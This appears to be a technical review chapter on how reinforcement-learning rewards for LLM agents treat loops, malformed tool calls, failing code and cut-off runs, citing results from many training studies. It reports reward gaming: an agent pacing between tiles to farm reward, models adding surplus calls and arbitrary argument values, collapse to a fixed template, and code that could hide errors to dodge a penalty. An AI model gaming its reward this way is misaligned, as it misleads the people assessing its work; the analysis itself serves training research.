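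| Next action | Untrained | DeLoop | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the looping call | 15.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Make the recorded recovery | 20.8% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Call `Done` | 3.6% | 24.0% | 26.0% |

Training made the agent less likely to repeat the loop but no more likely to follow the recorded recovery. Much of the probability removed from the loop moved to ending the attempt, which is the same risk the earlier softmax example showed.

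Chen and colleagues prove a related limit for agents that cannot tell which actions are loops. If every action has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a loop, an agent that averages at most $\varepsilon$ loops per task can average at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ actions, so it can loop less only by taking fewer actions. For example, with a 25% chance of looping and an average of half a loop per task, the agent can take at most two actions on average.

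Shorter attempts don't fully explain why DeLoop's agent looped less. Between steps 5 and 9, 4.1% of its actions were loops, against 22.3% for the untrained agent, so it also looped less in attempts of equal length. On the 164 tasks where DeLoop's agent answered within four steps on average, both agents solved 30.1%, but it needed 2.7 steps and the untrained agent needed 13.0, so on those tasks it had become more efficient rather than overly cautious.

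Stronger training made the agent too cautious. With a learning rate about four times higher, loops fell to 0.7% of tasks and attempts shortened to an average of 1.6 steps, but success dropped to 19.3%. Selecting for loop rate alone would therefore have favored the higher learning rate despite its lower success rate. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the agent averaged 2.1 steps and solved 16.3% of tasks.

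Chen and colleagues also counted useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned something new, such as a second look at a state the agent had changed. Their share of all repeats rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, which suggests that the agent learned to tell useful repeats from useless ones. The number of useful repeats still fell from about 1.6 per task to 0.3, because attempts were much shorter.

### Loop penalties in Pokémon Red

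*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) penalized loops by an agent playing the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. The agent, a small neural network trained with PPO, had to leave a house, reach tall grass and win a battle. It earned a reward of 1 for moving to a new tile and a little more for distance covered. Early agents paced between two tiles to collect the reward for movement, like the simulated bicycle that circled its starting point.

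The penalties applied when the agent visited a tile more than three times, followed a repeating pattern of actions or kept returning to the same small area. Pressing the same button more than three times in a row brought a penalty of 0.1, with a further 0.2 beyond five presses. Large penalties had made training collapse, so Mudireddy and Patibandla cut them to about a tenth of their original size, mostly between 0.02 and 0.2. The largest penalty also failed in ALFWorld, but the sizes are hard to compare because Mudireddy and Patibandla's agent earned many small rewards along the way.

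In samples of 1,000 attempts, the share with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. The loop detector uses the same tile counts and action patterns as the penalties, so the fall mainly shows that the agent learned to avoid what the penalties targeted. Policy entropy rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, and movement rose from 27% to 68% of actions. Mudireddy and Patibandla had also removed two menu buttons from the controls, which may explain part of these changes. They report that the agent left the house in about 65% of attempts, but give no comparison run without the penalties.

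### Repeats in successful attempts

A penalty on every repeat also lowers the reward of some successful attempts, and repeats predict failure more strongly in some environments than in others. Yu and colleagues counted a step as a repeat when Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning, took the same action in the same observed state for at least the third time. In ALFWorld, 44 of 134 attempts contained a repeat, and 14 of those succeeded. In MapReader, a text game about finding and delivering objects, only 3 of 64 attempts with repeats succeeded, while all 36 without repeats did.

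In MapReader, Yu and colleagues also blocked any action that Jev had already taken twice in the same state, so it had to choose another. Repeats fell from 5,462 to about 40 across the 100 tasks, and success rose from 39% to 62%. When they instead let a larger language model choose up to two actions after each detected loop, success reached 97%, even though 282 repeats remained. Blocking repeats helped the agent get out of some dead ends, but it still needed a better way to choose its next action.

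## Malformed tool calls and code that fails when it runs

A malformed tool call never reaches the environment, so the agent learns nothing about its task from making one. Code that fails when it runs also uses up a step, but the interpreter returns an error message that the agent can use to correct the program. Reward designs often penalize both, though the case for a penalty is stronger for malformed calls.

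### What the agent gets back

*T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a WebShop attempt in which malformed calls kept the agent from making progress. The customer wanted a men's shirt in a women's fit, and nothing on the first page of results matched. At step 6 the agent was still on that page, and it reasoned about the contradiction in the request for so long that it hit its output limit before writing an action. It only needed to open the next page. The same thing had apparently happened at step 4, because the history lists the action there as "on, but maybe that's", a fragment of unfinished reasoning.

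*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python programs. In one example, the model had to evaluate a polynomial at −2. Its program stopped with the error "'int' object is not subscriptable" because it had treated a single number as a list. The model changed how the program stored its results, and the new version ran and led to the right answer.

A parser can also return an error message. It could report that the complaints agent's first call lacks a closing bracket, but this would give the agent no information about order 4417. Whether an error counts as a malformed call or failing code also depends on the software. A Python program with a missing bracket is failing code if the interpreter reads it and reports a syntax error, but a malformed call if a parser rejects it first.

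### The format penalty in T²PO

*T²PO* runs any action that its strict or relaxed parser can find, but an output that fails the strict check lowers the final task reward by 0.1. The strict check requires the reasoning and the action to each have exactly one opening and one closing tag, and the output to contain no characters from another language. If the output has no action field, the software stores a placeholder instead. The relaxed parser keeps an agent that forgets a tag from wasting the step, because the agent still finds out what its action does.

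The description doesn't specify whether the penalty for ten badly formatted outputs in one attempt totals 0.1 or 1. If every output counts, an agent that gets the format wrong on all 15 WebShop steps loses 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for a perfect purchase. Even so, the penalty is unlikely to make an agent overly cautious, because the agent can write every useful action in the correct format.

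Wang, Cui and colleagues applied the penalty to every agent they trained by reinforcement learning, so *T²PO* has no comparison without it. Their other comparisons show that the penalty left much of the problem in place. Some outputs were malformed because the reasoning was too long, so *T²PO* tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token. Once this uncertainty has almost stopped changing, the software forces the model to end its reasoning and begin an action. This intervention raised the share of attempts in which the agent bought a fully suitable product from 73.3% to 81.6%. Shorter reasoning may also help in other ways, so the reduction in malformed calls might not explain the whole gain.

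Two simpler methods were aimed at the same problem. A fixed cap on reasoning length gave a success rate of 79.2%, while a reward for brevity gave 65.9%, the lowest in that comparison. The brevity reward adds as much as 0.5 for the shortest answers and subtracts as much as 0.5 for the longest, but a wrong answer can only lose reward, not gain it. An agent therefore loses reward when it reasons at length about a hard choice.

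Malformed calls can also come from the way the software detects a call. In *ToRL*, the software runs a program when the model writes a marker announcing the program's output. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that the software may never run a program if the model doesn't write this marker immediately after finishing it. Their own software runs any complete code block, which prevents this failure without changing the reward.

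### The gain from a format penalty

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a format penalty in *ARLArena*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on ALFWorld with GRPO and added one stabilising technique at a time.

| Technique added | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own high-scoring rollouts | +20.7 |
| Format penalty of 0.1 | +7.3 |
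| Penalty for drifting far from the starting model | +18.1 |

The format penalty helped, but less than the other two. The imitation stage had probably removed many malformed outputs before the penalty was applied, so it had fewer left to prevent. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The imitation stage also had a large effect in *T²PO*. Without it, success on WebShop fell from 81.6% to 61.3%, even with the format penalty.

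*ARLArena* also describes a case where GRPO's division by the standard deviation is useful. Early in training, many groups contain no successful rollout because of formatting errors. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, and seven incur the same formatting penalty. The one with correct formatting receives an advantage of +2.65, and the others receive −0.38 each. The model therefore learns the format quickly, even from tasks it cannot yet solve. The same magnification can teach an agent to avoid tools, as in the batch of 100 hard tasks, but correct formatting has no downside for the agent.

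Some trainers use dynamic filtering, which discards every group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. The filter checks only task success, so it also discards failed groups whose rewards differ because of the format penalty. With GRPO, filtering lowered success from 62.4% to 49.6% on ALFWorld and from 57.7% to 46.2% on WebShop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lost training signal about formatting. They argue that GiGPO, which also compares single actions taken in the same state, keeps enough other signals to make up for the loss. Filtering raised GiGPO's success on WebShop from 56.6% to 76.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 81.1% to 60.6%, which their argument does not explain.

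The proposed method, SAMPO, combines filtering with GiGPO's comparisons and a limit on how far each update can change the probability of a whole output. It solved 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks, so discarding failed groups need not be harmful when the rest of the training is stable. All of SAMPO's runs included the format penalty, so the results don't show what the penalty contributed.

A format penalty also did not keep outputs correctly formatted when training became unstable. Two methods with looser limits on each update, CISPO and SAPO, improved quickly on ALFWorld and then collapsed at around step 130. The share of correctly formatted outputs dropped sharply, and so did the success rate. Most of the damage came from outputs with negative advantages that training had already made less likely. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues excluded these outputs from the update, final success rose from 54%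 to 79% for CISPO and from 25% to 77% for SAPO. Penalties create negative advantages, so a larger format penalty might have made the collapse worse.

### Process models with and without a penalty

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested a much larger penalty on a task with a single output. The language model reads a description of a business process and writes a diagram of it in a structured text format. The output is invalid if software cannot turn it into a diagram with at least two elements, and the model gets no error message or second attempt.

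A valid diagram receives the average of three scores between 0 and 1. Syntactic quality measures how well the diagram follows 16 rules of the modelling language, such as having a start and an end. Pragmatic quality rewards diagrams that are simple enough to read, and semantic quality measures how closely the diagram matches a reference diagram. An invalid output receives −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other. The training method, GSPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does, using four outputs per description.

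Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with and without first fine-tuning them on example diagrams. They tested each model on 105 descriptions and averaged the quality scores over valid outputs only.

| Model | Reward if invalid | Valid outputs | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
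| Qwen, fine-tuned | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | −1 | 88 | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0 | 76 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.583 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | −1 | 94 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0 | 97 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.598 |

For the fine-tuned Llama, the penalty made no significant difference to any of the three scores. Rombach and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely producing invalid outputs, but only 36 of its 105 outputs were valid before reinforcement learning. A better explanation is that training already favors valid outputs without the penalty, because an invalid output earns zero and a valid diagram earns about 0.8.

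For example, suppose a group of four outputs has three valid ones, which earn 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and one invalid one. If the invalid output gets a penalty of −1, the advantages are +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. If it gets zero, they are +0.64, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73. Training discourages the invalid output equally strongly in both cases.

The fine-tuned Qwen produced slightly more valid diagrams without the penalty, but nearly all of them followed one small, simple template that satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules, regardless of the description. The standard deviation of its syntactic scores was only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty normally prevents this because different processes need different diagrams, so a model must vary its outputs to keep them valid.

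The results fit this explanation poorly. The template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so a model can stay valid without any variety. The penalty also didn't make the template less rewarding overall than the more varied model. If invalid outputs count as −1, the template averages 0.737 on the test descriptions and the varied model averages 0.724. If they count as 0, the template averages 0.746 and the varied model 0.762. Each version of training therefore produced the model that scores lower under the reward used in that version.

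The penalty may instead have slowed the drift towards simple diagrams. In the group of four, it cut the gap between the best and worst valid outputs from 0.12 to 0.05, so small differences in quality had less influence on the update. This happens only in groups with an invalid output, but such groups were probably common early on, when about a quarter of Qwen's outputs were invalid.

Each setting had only one training run, which matters more for Llama than for Qwen. Rombach and colleagues ran the version with the penalty twice, using separately written code for the same reward. Without fine-tuning, the two Llama runs had syntactic scores of 0.839 and 0.664, with 39 and 88 valid outputs. This gap makes Llama's results without fine-tuning almost impossible to interpret. Qwen's equivalent runs differed by at most 0.02, and its syntactic score fell without the penalty from both starting points,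 so the penalty likely affected Qwen. But the penalty didn't always prevent templates, since Llama collapsed into a narrow, low-quality pattern in two runs that had it.

### Zero reward or a small deduction

A designer can also set the reward for a badly formatted output to zero, however good its content. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) found that this worked better than small deductions. They used GRPO to train three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to answer each request with the right tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. The models often wrote a correct call but added a sentence such as "This is the correct tool call".

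When extra text led to only a small deduction, the models kept adding it. They also filled in arbitrary values when they were unsure of an argument, and made surplus calls to raise the chance that one would be right. When any extra text reduced the whole reward to zero, the models quickly stopped adding it. Paprunia and colleagues describe this comparison only in words and don't give the size of the deductions. They also changed other parts of the reward during the work, so the strict rule may not explain all of the improvement.

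The final reward gives 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments. Suppose one of four outputs makes a perfect call but adds an extra sentence, and the other three choose the right tool with wrong arguments and no extra text. If the extra sentence is penalized by 0.1, the perfect call earns 0.9 and the others earn 0.5. The perfect call's advantage is +1.73, so training makes both the call and the extra sentence more likely. Under the strict rule, the perfect call earns 0 and its advantage is −1.73, so training discourages the correct call along with the extra sentence.

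This worked for the smallest model, whose JSON was valid in 73% of cases before training and 100% afterwards. Its overall accuracy rose from 3.4% to 26.6%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote valid JSON from the start, and its accuracy rose from 6.1% to 71.1%, so most of its improvement came from choosing better tools and arguments. The final reward still gives partial credit for partly correct arguments. Unnecessary calls reduce the reward in proportion, and an output with one correct call and one unnecessary call receives 0.56.

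The strict rule suits tasks with a single output, where a formatting error affects only that output. An agent that gets the format wrong on 2% of steps makes at least one such error in 64% of 50-step attempts. Giving zero reward for any error would therefore discard most of its successful attempts, along with many sensible actions. The relaxed parser and small deduction in *T²PO* avoid this loss. A strict rule also works only if the model sometimes gets the format right, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every output earns zero.

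### A deduction for code that fails

*ToRL* directly tests a penalty for failing code. Li, Zou and Liu trained models on about 28,700 competition problems with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they deducted a further 0.5 from any answer containing code that failed to run. They had noticed that correct answers contained working code more often than wrong answers did.

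The deduction did not improve accuracy. A correct answer with failing code still earned 0.5, far more than any wrong answer. Li, Zou and Liu suspect that the deduction encouraged the model to write overly simple code that was less likely to fail but also less useful. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this. A test could compare the programs that the two models wrote for the same problems, for example by their length and the kinds of calculation they attempted.

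The reward arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a short program fails to run 5% of the time and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time. A longer program that searches every possibility fails to run 40% of the time but leads to a correct answer 58% of the time. Without the deduction, the average reward is 0 for the short program and 0.16 for the longer one. With the deduction, the averages are −0.025 and −0.04, so the less accurate program gets the higher reward.

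When the model can't solve a problem, GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the effect. If all 16 answers are wrong and one contains failing code, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, even if they contain simpler code or none.

The correlation between working code and correct answers is also weak grounds for penalizing code that fails. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, which fail more often, and the model gets more of these problems wrong anyway, so forcing the code to run would not make them easier.

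Bai and colleagues found that failing code can help, because it makes the model reflect on its program and revise it. Code that ran but contained a logical mistake could do more harm, because it returns a wrong number without warning. A deduction for failing code therefore penalises the errors that the model can most easily notice. The model could also avoid the deduction by writing programs that catch every error and carry on, which would hide the failures.

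The *ToRL* test probably understates the value of error messages. By default, the software ran only the first program in each answer, so a model whose program failed could read the error message but could not run a corrected version. An agent with dozens of calls can make much more use of a failed attempt, so a deduction for failure could harm it more.

### Alternatives to a deduction

The simplest alternative is to reward only the final answer. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu) does this by default, and the share of programs that ran without errors still rose during training. The share of answers that contained code also rose, from 40% to 80% within the first 100 steps, so the model's code became more reliable without the model using it less. *ToRL* also returns error messages to the model, shortened to the last line so that file paths don't fill the context. It excludes these messages from the training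 loss, so the model learns to respond to them but not to reproduce them.

Bai and colleagues also reward only the answer, giving 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for the *ToRL* model of the same size. Neither model's training deducted reward for failing code, so the gap does not measure the effect of penalties. But both results show that a model can learn to write working programs without such a deduction.

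When only the outcome counts, a failed call still uses up one of a limited number of steps, which hurts the agent only if it needed that step for something else. When Li, Zou and Liu raised the limit from one program per answer to two, average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, and a training step took 288 seconds instead of 237. Bai and colleagues raised their limit from two rounds to four during training to keep the model from settling too early on one way of using its calls.

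A designer can explicitly penalize each step without rewarding agents for giving up. In *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve picture puzzles by writing code that swaps pieces, shows the current picture or zooms in on part of it. Solving the puzzle adds 0.8 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.05. If the model fails, it receives the penalty for the maximum number of steps, however few it took. Stopping early therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and an agent that hasn't solved the puzzle loses nothing by continuing to try.

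With a limit of ten steps, for example, a puzzle solved in five steps earns 0.55 and a failure −0.5, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. If the model has an 80% chance of solving the puzzle in five steps, taking an extra step to zoom in first increases its expected reward only if it raises that chance above 84%. The lower reward for longer solutions can therefore still discourage careful checking, but much less than a rule that penalizes early failures only lightly.

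This scheme also avoids a problem with groups in which every rollout fails. All the rollouts receive the same step penalty, so GRPO has no difference in reward to magnify. Accuracy on two-by-two puzzles rose from 9.5% to 82.8%, but the model had first imitated 1,600 solutions from a stronger model, partly because it had been writing incorrect Python. Zeng and colleagues' ablations varied the training data but not the step penalty, so the penalty's share of the improvement is unknown.

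A trainer can also leave the reward unchanged and choose which successful rollouts to learn from. The rStar2-Agent system (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) draws more rollouts than it needs and keeps only the high-quality ones. One possible measure of quality is how few tool calls fail. Suppose a trainer draws eight rollouts of one task, and four succeed, with 0, 1, 4 and 6 failed calls. It keeps the successes with 0 and 1 failed calls and two of the four failed rollouts, chosen at random. Under GRPO, each of the two successes then has an advantage of +1, and each of the two failed rollouts has an advantage of −1.

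Here, failed calls affect the update only by influencing which successful rollouts the trainer keeps. An unsuccessful rollout gains nothing from having fewer failed calls, so the agent has no reason to avoid difficult calls on tasks it can't yet solve. If only one rollout succeeds, the trainer can keep it regardless of how many failed calls it contains.

Selecting rollouts wastes the computation spent on those the trainer discards, and tool use makes rollouts slow. In *ToRL*, a training step with one program per answer took twice as long as a step without tools. Selecting for few failed calls also favours successes that used no tools, unless the trainer measures failed calls as a share of all calls and requires at least one call. The discarded successes are often those in which the agent met an error and recovered from it. An agent trained only on successes without errors sees few examples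 of how to use an error message, so a trainer may want to keep some that contain errors.

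## Timeouts and cut-off runs in software engineering agents

A coding agent has to find the faulty code in a large project, change it and run the tests. This can take dozens of commands, while a mathematics agent may need only one or two programs to reach an answer. Many coding rollouts therefore reach a limit before the agent submits anything, and teams disagree about how to handle them. DeepSWE's developers, who released their coding agent in July 2025, leave these rollouts out of the update. Golubev and colleagues keep them and deduct reward for long attempts. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Master* that leaving out the cut-off rollouts made training collapse.

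All three teams test their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changed version of the program passes all the tests, including those that the original program failed.

### Slow commands and cut-off rollouts

A call timeout stops only one command, but a slow command can also lead to the whole episode being cut off if the limit counts time. Song, Huang and colleagues allow 150 steps and 5,400 seconds per rollout, or 36 seconds per step on average. A test command that hangs for ten minutes uses one step but a ninth of the time. Golubev and colleagues base their penalty on steps alone, so a command that hangs reduces the reward no more than one that lists a folder.

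For both teams, the slow command lowers the reward only if the agent then runs out of time or steps. Deducting reward for each timeout, as in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, gives a more direct signal. The complaints agent, for example, might learn to look up order 4417 alone instead of comparing every order with every other.

But some slow calls are worth the risk of a timeout. Suppose a coding agent can run either one quick test or the full set of tests, which exceeds its time limit 30% of the time. If a correct repair earns a reward of 1 and each timeout is penalized by 0.1, running the full set lowers the reward by 0.03 on average. Running it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct repair by more than three percentage points. The coding runs provide no evidence on how such a penalty works in practice, because their rewards depend only on how the whole rollout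 went.

### Masking in DeepSWE

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent the company built with the Agentica team. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning, without first training it to imitate successful rollouts. The project's technical post, also titled *DeepSWE*, reports more than 4,500 training tasks from a collection called R2E-Gym.

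The model card *DeepSWE-Preview* describes "compact filtering", in which the trainer masks the loss for any rollout that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute limit. According to Song, Huang and colleagues, the DeepSWE team found that this made training more stable. Golubev and colleagues say such masking is usually meant to reduce noise in the reward. A reward of zero for a cut-off rollout is hard to interpret, since the agent may have been stuck, close to finishing or working on a slow machine.

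The trained agent solved 42.2% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model. Masking was one of several changes to standard GRPO in this run, so the gain does not measure the effect of masking alone.

Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding cut-off rollouts. In many of the longest rollouts in their training, the agent was stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding these rollouts means the agent never receives a negative advantage for looping, so it may loop more often as training continues. They give no figures for this effect, but the way advantages are calculated supports their concern.

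Suppose that three of ten rollouts of a task submit a correct repair and earn a reward of 1, while three submit a wrong repair and four loop until the limit, all earning 0. The average reward is 0.3, so each correct repair has an advantage of 0.7 and every other rollout has an advantage of −0.3. The advantages add up to +1.2 for the six submitted rollouts and −1.2 for the four loops, so training favours submitting over looping. Masking the loops out of the loss removes the −1.2, which is half of the difference between the two totals. If the trainer also leaves the loops out of the average, the average rises to 0.5 and the advantages of the submitted rollouts add up to zero. The agent then still learns which repairs to submit, but the update no longer favours submitting over looping.

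Song, Huang and colleagues describe DeepSWE as giving cut-off rollouts a reward of zero before masking them. These rollouts therefore probably still count towards the average reward, which would preserve half of the pressure to finish.

Golubev and colleagues also object that discarding rollouts by hand-written rules biases the training data, because the update assumes that the data come from the policy itself. They saw the effects of a similar bias by accident when they upgraded the software that generates rollouts midway through training, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default. Test scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 training iterations, and recovered once the team restored unfiltered sampling.

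### A penalty that grows with each step

Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that deducts reward for very long outputs. DAPO measures length in tokens, but they changed the measure to steps. For a rollout of $n$ steps, the reward is

$$r - \max\left(0,\; \frac{n - L}{T - L}\right)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct repair and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the number of steps at which the penalty begins, and $T$ is the step limit. $L$ was 10 throughout training, while $T$ was 40 in the first stage and 80 in the second. In the first stage, a 25-step rollout therefore has a penalty of $(25 - 10)/(40 - 10) = 0.5$.

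| Steps | Success, limit 40 | Failure, limit 40 | Success, limit 80 | Failure, limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 40 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 80 | – | – | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The penalty reaches −1 at the step limit, which cancels the whole reward for success. A correct repair on the last permitted step therefore scores the same as a wrong repair submitted within ten steps, but a failure can never score higher than a success.

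The penalty also starts early for this kind of work. In the rollouts that Song, Huang and colleagues collected from two stronger models, most solved tasks took 20 to 60 steps. Those models used different tools, but it seems likely that few successful runs would avoid the penalty.

The penalty for each step beyond the threshold is 1/30 in the first stage and 1/70 in the second. Suppose an agent has a repair ready at step 20 and could use another 15 steps to test it. The extra testing increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points in the first stage, or about 21 in the second. Doubling the step limit therefore also cut the penalty for careful testing by more than half.

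The risk of giving up is greatest on tasks the agent cannot yet solve. Suppose all ten rollouts of a task fail, nine at the step limit and one with a hasty submission at step 10. The trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the hasty rollout gets +3.00 and the others get −0.33 each. Without the timeout penalty, all ten would have an advantage of zero, and the trainer would drop them.

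The agent did not visibly learn to give up. In the second stage, its rollouts grew longer on average, and more of them ended with a submission. This is only weak evidence for the penalty, because a higher step limit also gives the agent more time to finish.

The model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the start and 20.5% after imitating its own successful rollouts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 35.7% in the first stage and 39.0% in the second. The second stage made little difference on newer tasks from May and June 2025. The score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May tasks and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the June tasks. Golubev and colleagues did not train an agent without the penalty, so these results are for the whole recipe.

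### Collapse in SWE-Master

Song, Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful rollouts from two stronger models. When reinforcement learning began, about 20% of the agent's rollouts were cut off. The agent would write tests, revise them and write more tests without submitting its repair. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

Song, Huang and colleagues then checked the code left by the cut-off rollouts and found that the agent had already solved the task in 24.3% of them. These rollouts, about one in twenty of the total, were recorded as failures. The researchers suggest that the agent kept working because it was too unsure of its repair to stop checking it, or because it had written tests so strict that a correct repair could not pass them.

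Their solution was to submit the code automatically at the cut-off and give half the usual reward if it passed:

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submits its repair} \\ 0.5\,r & \text{if it reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens} \\ 0 & \text{if the container fails} \end{cases}$$

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the container or the server fails} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

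As before, $r$ is 1 for a correct repair and 0 otherwise. The container is the isolated copy of the project in which the agent works. $M$ is the loss mask, and $M = 0$ removes the rollout from the update. The trainer also excludes container failures when it calculates the rewards, so their reward of 0 doesn't affect the agent.

A group of four rollouts shows how the treatments differ. One rollout submits a correct repair and another submits a wrong one. The other two reach the limit, one with a correct repair in place and one without. The table gives the advantages under RLOO, the method Song, Huang and colleagues use.

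| Treatment of cut-offs | Correct, submitted | Wrong, submitted | Correct, cut off | Wrong, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of zero | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Masked, zero kept in the average | +1.00 | −0.33 | none | none |
| Masked, left out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | none | none |
| Automatic submission, half reward | +0.83 | −0.50 | +0.17 | −0.50 |

When an agent makes a correct repair but reaches the limit before submitting it, a reward of zero makes the steps that led to the repair less likely. Masking the rollout avoids this, but it also removes the penalty for rollouts that reached the limit without a repair. Only automatic submission gives the two kinds of rollout different rewards.

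A correct repair at the cut-off earns half a reward, so its advantage is positive only if the other rollouts average less than 0.5. If the other three all submit correct repairs, its advantage is −0.50. The rule therefore encourages long attempts on hard tasks and discourages them on easy ones, without a separate penalty for each step.

Song, Huang and colleagues compared this reward with DeepSWE's masking, starting from the same model. The reward declined steadily with masking until training collapsed, whereas with automatic submission it rose from about 0.35 and then levelled off, while rollouts grew longer. Policy entropy fell gradually but did not collapse.

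They attribute the disagreement with DeepSWE to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without an imitation stage and used only R2E-Gym, which they consider relatively simple. Their own model had already learned to make long attempts from a more varied set of tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the starting model and the data separately, so the experiment cannot confirm it.

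The comparison also changes more than the masking. Automatic submission identifies successes that masking ignores, and these then earn the half reward. A run that submitted the code automatically but still masked the cut-off rollouts would show how much each change contributed.

The imitation stage may have caused part of the problem. Song, Huang and colleagues removed all rollouts with more than 100 steps or 80,000 tokens from the imitation data, mainly to avoid running out of memory. Reinforcement learning then allowed 150 steps and 108,000 tokens, so the agent had no examples of how to finish an attempt longer than 100 steps.

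The final agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8% after imitation. A smaller 4-billion-parameter model improved from 27.6% to 33.4%. These gains come from the whole training recipe, as with the other two runs.

After reinforcement learning, the agent also took more steps, averaging about 111 per test task compared with 94 before. Many attempts took 120 to 140 of the 150 permitted steps, and some of the extra steps were probably unnecessary. After further training with better tools for finding code, the agent averaged 92 steps and still solved 61.0%. Song, Huang and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to the tools and partly to changes in behaviour from the extra training.

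### An experiment where masking helped

In *IMAgent*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with an agent that answers questions about several images. The agent can zoom in on part of an image or look at a whole image again, with at most five tool calls per question. The trainer masks any rollout that exceeds this limit, grows too long or ends without an answer.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the paper's own multi-image test was 49.2% with the mask and 46.2% without it. On V\*, a test of fine detail in single images, accuracy was 88.5% with the mask and 84.3% without it. Gains were smaller on most other tests, and accuracy on one general multi-image test fell slightly, from 56.7% to 56.4%.

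Dong and colleagues explain that without the mask, the low reward for cut-off rollouts discourages long interactions, so the agent explores fewer ways of using its tools. On questions with several images, which need more tool calls, the agent then learns to stop looking too early.

When a coding agent is cut off, it leaves a changed program that the trainer can test, whereas an agent that has not yet answered a question leaves nothing to submit or grade. The trainer must then either give the unanswered rollout a reward of zero or mask it, and masking at least avoids discouraging useful calls. Masking is a worse choice for a coding agent if many of its cut-off rollouts contain correct repairs or loops.

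### Faults outside the agent

A busy server can also cause a timeout in a call that would normally have finished, and longer calls are more at risk. Suppose a quick check takes 5 seconds and a full test takes 45, with a limit of 60 seconds per call. If the machine occasionally runs at half speed, the quick check still finishes in 10 seconds, but the full test would need 90 and times out. A penalty for timeouts then teaches the agent to avoid full tests, even though the slow server caused the timeout. More training data will not correct this, because slow servers keep stopping the same kind of call.

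Failures with a clear record are the easiest to separate. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains models inside complete agent products such as Claude Code. Each runs in a sandbox, a temporary computer environment for one rollout. If the sandbox fails to start or returns a connection error, the trainer excludes the rollout from both the average and the update. Song, Huang and colleagues do the same for containers that fail to start.

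A timeout is harder to classify because the record shows only that time ran out. Song, Bai and colleagues list execution timeouts among infrastructure failures unrelated to the model. But a program with an infinite loop also times out, and Pu and colleagues count such a loop as the agent's failure. *SWE-Master* treats every rollout that reaches the time limit as the agent's responsibility, even if a slow machine caused the timeout.

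Even a malformed call may not be the agent's fault. Many agent products parse a tool call piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Song, Bai and colleagues found that such a parser occasionally cut off a correct call. They now wait for the whole output and parse it once, so the agent is not blamed for a parser error.

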